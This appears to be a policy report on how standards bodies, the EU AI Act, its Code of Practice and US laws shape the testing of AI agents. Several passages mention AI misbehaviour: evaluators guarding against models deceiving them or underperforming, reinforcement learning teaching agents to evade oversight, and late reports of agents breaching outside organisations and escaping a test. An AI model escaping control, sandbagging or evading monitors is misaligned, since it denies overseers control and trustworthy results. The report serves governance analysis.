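A guideline that set one temperature for every model could have lowered one model's score on the hacking tasks while leaving the other's unchanged. UK AISI therefore suggests trying several settings for each model on a few tasks before running the full test. The token result may not hold for newer models, which can make better use of long attempts. The agents also ran into bugs in the hacking environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed.

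A year earlier, the Network's members had found that AI judges could not reliably replace people in assessing what agents did. This suggests another reason for leaving agents out of a document about automated grading, though the Network does not state it.

The institutes did not share the work evenly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member to check the first two. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead part of the work. They acknowledge that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada, neither of which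 is recorded as running models, wanted larger roles. But the practices that institutes agree on will mostly reflect the experience of the few that ran the tests.

### Should a guideline stay voluntary?

A guideline gives evaluators a shared vocabulary and a checklist, and it helps buyers ask better questions. A procurement officer who has read NIST's AI 800-2 can ask a vendor how many times it ran each task, but the vendor does not have to answer, and NIST will not inspect the vendor's tests.

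American officials prefer this arrangement. NIST says it champions an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that in August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had breached companies.

The best argument for leaving guidelines voluntary is that the methods are immature. If Congress had made the January draft compulsory, companies would now have to follow rules that treat repeated runs as a matter of cost and leave out an agent's confidence. Changing those rules might take another law. The centre also learns by working with the companies whose models it tests, and they might share less if its findings could lead to fines. The Network was able to adapt the draft within six months partly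 because it wasn't binding.

However, companies have less reason to comply the more they have to hide. Suppose two vendors' agents each succeed 90 percent of the time, with unpredictable failures. One vendor follows the Princeton advice and reports that its agent completes a task eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time. The other reports 90 percent from a single run. An airline comparing the two figures might well buy from the vendor that disclosed less.

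Buyers' questions also do little to help people who never bought the product. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the incident practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Under the practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but the practices are voluntary, so victims cannot use them to make developers do either.

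The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that a guideline can also become compulsory in practice without any legislature debating it, because evaluation results are increasingly used for professional credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance.

The case for voluntary rules is much stronger for test methods than for disclosure. A law could require companies to publish the number of runs, the scaffold and the budget behind any score they advertise. Because it would not prescribe any of these, it would not need rewriting each time the methods improved. Under such a law, the airline would at least know that one vendor's 90 percent came from a single run.

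## How international standards bodies write and vote on a standard

NIST can finish a guideline on its own authority, but a standard from ISO and IEC needs the votes of many countries. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has an AI subcommittee called SC 42, which works on standards for testing AI systems. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry.

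### From proposal to publication

The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (2026) sets out the procedure. Countries that commit to a committee's work are its "participating members", and their votes count most.

| Stage | Text | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early study | The committee | Dropped after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members | 12-week vote, sometimes 8 |
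| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group, by consensus | Set for each project |
| Committee (sometimes skipped) | Committee draft | The chair judges consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12-week vote |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | 6-week vote |
| Publication | International Standard | No further vote | Within 6 weeks |

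A proposal has to come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the organisations' management, or an outside organisation with the right kind of liaison status, so a researcher cannot submit one directly. Someone in Britain who wanted a standard for testing whether agents stay within a budget would probably start with BSI, the British national body. The proposer nominates a project leader and is expected to supply a first draft, or at least an outline.

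Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also promise to provide experts, so a proposal can win the vote and still fail if too few countries will work on it. The experts then write the working draft. Countries appoint most of them, but they act in a personal capacity.

Countries have their main opportunity to change the content at the committee draft stage, when the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard, but they can't veto the draft. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members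 can settle the matter.

In the enquiry and approval votes, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

The second condition can be stricter. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members at its May 2026 meeting. If only those 25 voted, seven votes against would defeat a draft, because seven is more than a quarter of 25. If 15 other countries also voted, all in favour, nine participating members would have to vote against the draft to defeat it. Neither the United States nor China could defeat a draft alone, but the ten EU countries on the list could if they voted together. The same rules apply to SC 42, which has its own list of members.

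Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft. If a laboratory discovered during the last vote that a grader accepted empty answers, countries could reject the draft or approve it and leave the fault to be fixed later. After publication, the committee can correct an error that could lead people to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, but replacing outdated material requires an amendment or revision, with new drafts and votes.

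### Time limits and faster routes

With the usual deadlines, a standard that goes through every stage spends at least 38 weeks waiting for countries to vote or comment. Writing the text and dealing with comments take longer. ISO's proposal form offers development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, and most of the new projects ISO (2026) listed for August 2026 were on the 36-month track. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a standard can get one extension of up to a year.

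Time spent on testing between laboratories does not count towards the limit. A committee drafting an agent test could therefore have several laboratories run it and compare their results, as the government institutes did in their joint exercise on agents, without losing drafting time. This would be worthwhile because many benchmark faults have been found only after release.

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need fewer rounds of voting. A Technical Specification is for subjects still under development. It can contain requirements, but after the proposal it needs only one eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification is for urgent needs and can be an existing document from an outside organisation. It needs one eight-week vote with a simple majority and lasts at most six years. Competing specifications on the same subject can exist side by side. A committee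 could adopt a published agent test this way within months, and laboratories could try it alongside a competing one before anyone chose between them.

The first review of a standard is due within five years of publication. Each time the committee confirms the text, it can schedule the next review up to 12 years ahead. It can start a revision earlier if the text needs one, and it would have to do so for a test of agents, because tests such as AgentDojo change much faster than this schedule allows for.

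### What ISO/IEC have written on testing AI

SC 42's main publication on testing is *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), a Technical Specification that applies an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers start with a system's risks and use them to choose test practices and techniques. For the flight-booking agent, they might identify overspending as a risk and then test budgets just above and just below the cheapest fare.

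An earlier summary of the ISO/IEC draft also says that it explains how to use AI metrics with these techniques and matches testing processes to the stages of a system's life. The document is purely a process standard, because its stated scope does not include a shared set of tasks, a number of runs or a pass mark.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming. It will define terms, describe ways to attack AI systems, and explain how to plan and carry out an assessment. The guidance will be "technology-agnostic", so it is unlikely to prescribe attacks specific to agents. That would leave open the choice of attacks, which mattered a lot in the American work on AgentDojo.

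Work on Part 7 began in April 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still shows it at an early stage. Under the 36-month limit, Part 7 would have until April 2028 to reach its approval vote.

Part 3 has taken longer. It covers ways to check that an AI system meets its specification and suits its purpose, including mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a vote on a project with Part 3's title, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a second version of the final draft. ISO/IEC also includes a part on generative systems that people control with prompts in a list of related standards. None of these four parts is specifically about agents.

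### ITU, IEEE and ETSI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, took less than a year to move a document on evaluating AI agents from proposal to approval. ITU's *Proposed new work item on requirements and evaluation methods* (2024) dates from April 2024, and members approved the resulting document, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), number F.748.46, in March 2025.

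ITU's members are governments, but companies and research institutes can also join and propose work. Under its faster procedure, a group of members agrees on a text, which is approved after a short comment period unless someone raises a substantial objection. F.748.46 took 51 days to pass this last step, according to ITU's dates. ISO/IEC's last two votes take 18 weeks, not counting the time needed to deal with comments.

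The main chapter of F.748.46 covers four abilities: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. An appendix gives formulae for common measures. According to an ITU overview of agent standards, F.748.46 specifies methods for testing and rating these abilities, so it goes further than a general call for evaluation. But its table of contents has no heading for a common set of tasks, resistance to attack, or repeated runs. Two laboratories could use the same formula to calculate the share of tasks completed but test agents on tasks of very different difficulty.

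ITU has continued to add documents on agents. On 29 August 2026 it approved F.748.93, a framework for agents from different makers to work together. *AI Standards for Global Impact* says that ITU's security group is analysing the risks at each step from perception to action, and ITU (2026) records a new project on agents that customers rent as a cloud service. ITU can evidently approve documents quickly, partly because general frameworks attract little opposition. A document that set a maximum hijacking rate would probably meet more opposition.

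IEEE, the international engineers' association, lets individuals vote on some projects and companies on others. A draft normally passes if at least 75 percent of the voting group return their ballots and at least 75 percent of those voting yes or no approve. Researchers can join many working groups without going through a national body. IEEE co-publishes the software testing series behind Part 2, and ITU lists two IEEE projects as related to F.748.46. P3394 concerns the interface through which agents communicate, and P3428 concerns agents in education.

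Companies, universities and public authorities can join the European telecommunications body ETSI directly. One of its technical committees can approve a technical specification by itself, but a full European Standard also needs the votes of national standards bodies. ETSI's EN 304 223, a full standard, sets basic security requirements for AI. It requires developers to test the security of their systems before release and recommends independent testers, but it does not specify which attacks to try or what result is good enough.

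### How a researcher takes part

A researcher who wants to change an ISO/IEC draft usually joins a national committee, which can nominate them as an expert in a working group. The working group's head can also invite a guest with relevant expertise to at most two meetings. After that, the guest needs a nomination from a national body or a liaison organisation.

Liaison status gives an outside organisation access to drafts and the right to comment, but no vote. Category A organisations can propose new work and appoint experts. They must be non-profit and have members worldwide or across a broad region. Category C organisations contribute to a single working group, cannot lead it, and must have a process for reaching consensus among the people they represent. Each application needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. An international association of evaluators might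 qualify, but a single university laboratory would struggle to. In late 2024 SC 42 had more than 80 liaisons, many of them with other standards committees. Only 19 were in Category A and two in Category C.

A researcher can also influence a standard without attending any meetings. ISO/IEC note that the content of a standard may come from journal articles and original research, so a committee can adopt a published method. This takes the least effort, but other people decide which details to keep. A researcher who wants the standard to retain particular details, such as why a grader fails, may want to attend when the committee condenses the method's description.

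### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to speed up the first stages by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public input. NIST says it chooses a topic, publishes an outline, turns that into a full draft, and submits the draft to a standards body through the usual channels. It considered four topics and chose two: the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems.

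NIST released the text on documentation in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). In August, 17 months after the project began, the text on testing was still an outline. NIST says the testing text will offer a general framework based on each organisation's own requirements and will "not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The finished text will therefore contain no hijacking test for a standards body to adopt.

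NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is just as general. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on tests meant to suit everyone. Both projects could help companies plan their testing better, but neither would make scores comparable between companies.

A zero draft can save a working group months of writing, but it doesn't shorten the votes that follow. NIST also cannot submit one to SC 42 by itself, because the American member is ANSI, a private organisation. Zero drafts have a better chance of broadening participation, since anyone can comment on one without joining a committee.

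### National rivalry

Governments care who writes these documents partly because of trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are generally expected to base their product rules on international standards. A method that suits one country's companies can therefore shape rules elsewhere. SC 42 also cooperates with JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards.

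According to NIST, the American testing centre's tasks include helping "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the zero drafts under a White House instruction to use the US position in standards bodies to promote approaches that favour innovation. American officials therefore see the drafts as a way to gain influence as well as save time.

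China has been active in agent standards both at ITU and at home. All three supporting members listed for F.748.46 are Chinese: the industry ministry, China Telecom and a research institute in Nanjing. In December 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios based on large scale model* (2025), a domestic standard on what agents should be able to do. It took effect a month later. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports writing AI standards through ITU, ISO and IEC, where the country already has considerable experience.

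Neither the United States nor China controls SC 42. In late 2024 its chair and committee manager were American, and a Chinese expert led one of its working groups. Two people nominated by BSI led the joint group that handles testing. The directives require officers to set aside national positions. The chair still has real influence, because the chair largely decides whether there is consensus, but a draft that served only American companies could lose the later votes. Announcing an aim of dominance may make those votes harder to win.

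The rivalry could eventually force developers to test the same agent twice, under incompatible American and Chinese methods. For now, a company could probably follow both Part 2 and F.748.46 with a single set of tests, because neither document appears to specify the tasks.

### Who can afford to take part

Critics object that the cost of taking part and the price of the texts shut out academics. ISO sells the 34 pages of Part 2 for 159 Swiss francs, and anyone comparing several standards has to pay for each. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for rating how well engineered an agent is and compares the scheme with existing standards. The researchers read every other work they discuss in full, but only the titles, scopes and previews of the ISO/IEC standards, so they matched their scheme to the standards by topic, without citing particular requirements.

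ISO usually replies that sales of standards cover much of the cost of developing and maintaining them, and help it stay impartial. Without that income, it might depend more on governments or large companies, which would be bad for academics too. Participants can read the drafts, and under the directives committees should work by correspondence and electronic means where possible, which reduces travel. SC 42 has also supported a request to make its standard on AI terms free. However, national bodies set their own conditions for joining, and some charge for a committee seat. Researchers without an employer's support also have to find the time.

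A standards body does not have to charge readers. ITU and ETSI let anyone download their standards for free, although both rely on membership contributions that many small groups could not afford. A modest price may do little harm for a document about management processes, but test methods improve when outsiders look for flaws in them. Zhu and colleagues found faults in ten agent benchmarks because they could examine the tasks and run the graders themselves.

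## How European law gives standards legal effect

A company can usually ignore an ISO/IEC standard on testing AI unless a customer asks for it. The EU's AI Act gives companies stronger reasons to follow certain standards. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can show compliance by following European standards that the European Commission has requested and approved. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard covers those evaluations yet, so a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed guidance.

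Both sets of rules can apply to one agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have both the agent and the model to regulate. If a start-up sells a recruitment agent that runs on a leading developer's model, the start-up is responsible for the agent under the high-risk rules, and the developer is responsible for the model under Article 55. A flight-booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so its seller would mainly have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

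### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985 the EU has tended to put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leave the technical detail to standards. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, setting out which legal requirements the standards must cover.
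2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through national standards bodies.
3. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national members then normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

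This last step, known as citation, creates the presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. According to the European Commission's guide to AI standards, each cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A company that follows a standard on logging therefore gains no presumption about accuracy. A company may instead ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in its own way, without the presumption.

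Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards would be hard for an agent test to meet. Standards should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and their tests should be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. AgentDojo's fixed attacks would meet the reproducibility criterion more easily than CAISI's tailored ones. A standard that only required companies to test for hijacking "appropriately" would probably leave too much room for arbitrary choices.

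The Commission has already turned down one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. It covers many of the same subjects as Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the Commission concluded that "risk" has a different meaning in each and that their aims differ. Following ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with Article 17. If JTC 21's standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace them. In February it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if finished standards failed its review.

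### Three years to the first standard for the Act

JTC 21 missed its deadline by more than a year. It explained the delay in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee said the work was technically complex and the first of its kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The Commission reviewed every draft in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

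| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | A new request replaces the first, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management, the first standard supporting the Act |
| July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties takes effect |
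| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other requested standards as under development. By then, quality management was the only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request with a cited standard.

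The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. The legislators postponed them partly because standards were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, according to *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official text. They also cited slow national authorities.

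The postponement spares companies from guessing what an inspector will accept, but people such as job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against faulty hiring systems. It also means that a delay in a technical committee can hold up a law that elected politicians have already passed, even though the standards are supposed to be optional.

### What the shortened procedure skips

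In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the development of standards in two ways. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which would normally do the drafting, would receive the texts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry then ended with a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC would publish without a formal vote.

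Under the shortened procedure, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. Suppose a researcher notices during the enquiry that an agent can pass a required test by doing nothing, as Zhu and colleagues found with τ-bench's impossible tasks. The committee could normally repair the test before the formal vote, but under the shortened procedure the faulty test would be published if the enquiry result was positive, and repaired in a second edition. The Commission could still refuse to cite the first edition, but only if its officials recognised how serious the fault was.

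Committee members outside the drafting group have good reason to object, because they lose much of their say over the wording and their national bodies lose the final vote. CEN-CENELEC responds that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that every draft still goes to the working groups, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The boards also consulted the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and promised to begin work on the next versions immediately after publication.

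This answers the complaint that outsiders will be unable to see or comment on the drafts, but not the complaint that nobody has to act on their comments before the standard is published. The argument from urgency is also weaker now, because the high-risk duties were less than ten months away when the boards made their decision, and the earliest of them now start in December 2027. CEN and CENELEC could use some of the extra time to restore the formal vote for drafts that attract serious technical objections.

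### How far the standards reach agents

EN 18286, the first standard published in support of the AI Act, covers an organisation's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. It does not specify how to test agents, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that it "changes everything". The start-up with the recruitment agent would need orderly procedures for testing it, but the standard does not set how many applications to run through the agent, how often to repeat each one, or how many unfair rejections would be too many.

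The standard may still do some good. ANEC, the European consumer body whose experts helped write EN 18286, welcomes it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. Inspectors will be able to identify a clear fault when a company has no record of any testing, though they will find it harder to challenge a company that has carefully documented a poor test.

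The drafts still in progress address agents more directly, although neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, because the Act's definition of an AI system already covers "varying levels of autonomy" and does not need updating whenever engineers change their designs. The choice also lets the committee avoid disagreements over what counts as an agent. The disadvantage is that no draft is specifically about testing agents.

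| Draft | Subject | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Providers must consider how autonomous a system is and how its behaviour adapts |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Records would help to reconstruct a long chain of actions |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Agents take many steps without asking for approval |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Access to tools gives attackers more to exploit |

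In January 2026, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists these topics as three parts and describes all the drafts in the table as still under development.

Outsiders cannot check the details because all ongoing standards projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Nannini and colleagues could therefore cite individual clauses only from the quality management draft, which had been through its public enquiry. For the other standards, they infer from the Act's requirements what any adequate standard would have to contain, so part of their account is a prediction.

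Nannini and colleagues identify several gaps for agents. One concerns permissions, such as whether a recruitment agent can open salary records. They argue that a cybersecurity standard for systems that use tools has to address where such limits are placed. Several of CAISI's commenters wanted fixed controls outside the model. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can teach an agent to evade human oversight.

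Nannini and colleagues treat drift as the most serious problem. An agent that stores past cases may rank applicants differently in December than it did when its provider tested it in June. A "substantial modification" to a system has legal consequences under the Act, but it is unclear when ordinary adaptation becomes one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that accepted this conclusion would need to keep testing the agent after selling it or limit what the agent can store.

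Research on agent security also arrived too late for the January draft on cybersecurity. This research included a survey of attacks and defences and a list from OWASP, a security community, of the ten main risks in agentic applications. JTC 21 could still use this work, but waiting for new research leaves companies without a standard for longer.

The supporting standards on evaluation cover language processing, computer vision, and tasks such as classification and recommendation. They could be used to measure whether the recruitment agent reads a CV correctly, but not whether it completes a long task without exceeding its authority. A test for that would fit better in a general draft on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 had one in January, numbered 18229-2, but Portail Qualité's July list uses that number for transparency and shows no general draft on accuracy or robustness. The list includes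 only major projects, so the work may be continuing under another name.

Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues also note that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as one possible subject for its future advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

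### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how JTC 21 works. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards, and that rules with legal effect should not come from a committee whose members' employers are secret. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

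The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That would leave companies in the minority, but the figure is hard to assess. The questionnaire results are behind a login, the Commission holds no official statistics of its own, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients, the group whose interests Corporate Europe Observatory wanted disclosed.

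The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since an employee whose company pays for weeks of drafting can do more than a volunteer who attends occasional meetings. Some smaller interests do have important roles, though. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, leads the working group responsible for both quality management and risk management. The EU gives it about €1.65 million a year for standards work of all kinds, while ANEC receives €1.37 million and the trade union confederation €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

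The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude AI companies, which have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. This is a good reason for letting the companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret, since an expert can disclose an employer and still contribute. Under CEN and CENELEC's current code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

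The two sides also disagreed about how far EU case law applies. In 2016 the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the drafting should therefore be open too. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes can stay private. By that reasoning, the public has had a claim to read EN 18286 since October 2026, but has no right to see the committee's drafts and minutes.

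The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request two days later. The Commission has considerable leverage because it requests the standards, helps to pay for them and decides whether to cite them.

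### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's timeline. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead.

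The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show how they meet their obligations, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance in other ways. Following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, because only a cited harmonised standard can do that. The Code is faster to change than a European standard, which is an advantage while evaluation methods are still developing.

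ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks singled out in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must analyse these risks, partly by evaluating their models. Appendix 3 sets out how they should conduct these evaluations.

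According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators or performing below its ability. The effort must match both what likely misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Evaluators might change the scaffold, tools, prompts or computing budget, or train the model further.

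The chapter in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not providers of AI systems, so it does not regulate the start-up's recruitment agent. But it still affects agents indirectly, through how models are tested. If a developer expects customers to build agents with its model, testing the model only as a chatbot would not match the expected use. Similarly, someone assessing the model's hacking ability would need to give it the kind of tools and scaffold that a capable criminal group could assemble.

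The Code does not require all developers to use the same scaffold, which suits tests of dangerous abilities but makes developers' scores hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company practices includes flexible token limits in hacking tests and scoring that allows five attempts. Either choice could raise a model's score.

Under the Code, developers should also give competent evaluation teams adequate resources. The evaluator METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework for companies to adapt, with sections on team qualifications, resources, choosing suitable tests and running them rigorously. METR placed it in the public domain, so developers can copy its suggestions into their compliance documents without a committee vote.

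Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

The "similarly safe" exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. If a developer tests a new model with a poor scaffold and it scores no higher than an older model that outsiders have already examined, the developer might avoid an external evaluation that would have exposed the poor scaffold. The other exemption could become common if there are too few qualified evaluators. Even when a developer appoints one, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that means, so the evaluator may have too little time or information to do good work.

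The Code may influence testing beyond Europe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape what governments elsewhere expect of leading developers.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

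So far the Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, also reports that the Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, contrasts the requests with the Office's cooperative approach before August.

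The Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had gained access to outside organisations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says it did so because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Office can ask about these subjects more easily because the Code already sets out what developers should do.

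*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It might not, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies make available in the EU, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in Europe.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Uuk's newsletter, three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote an open letter urging the Office to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also point out that the strictest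 duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

The AI Office gained some experience by running hacking tests with the British and Australian institutes in the joint exercise on agents. But to check a developer's results, it would need access to the model, the scaffold and the transcripts, and people who can rerun the tests. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

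## How American laws, regulators and buyers take up evaluation methods

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk and publish how they do it. None of the laws specifies a test. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. Bank regulators, government buyers, insurers and courts can also effectively require a test method, often without writing it into a rule.

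### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law names no test, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it adopts key elements of a report by a California expert working group. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat much of SB 53's wording.

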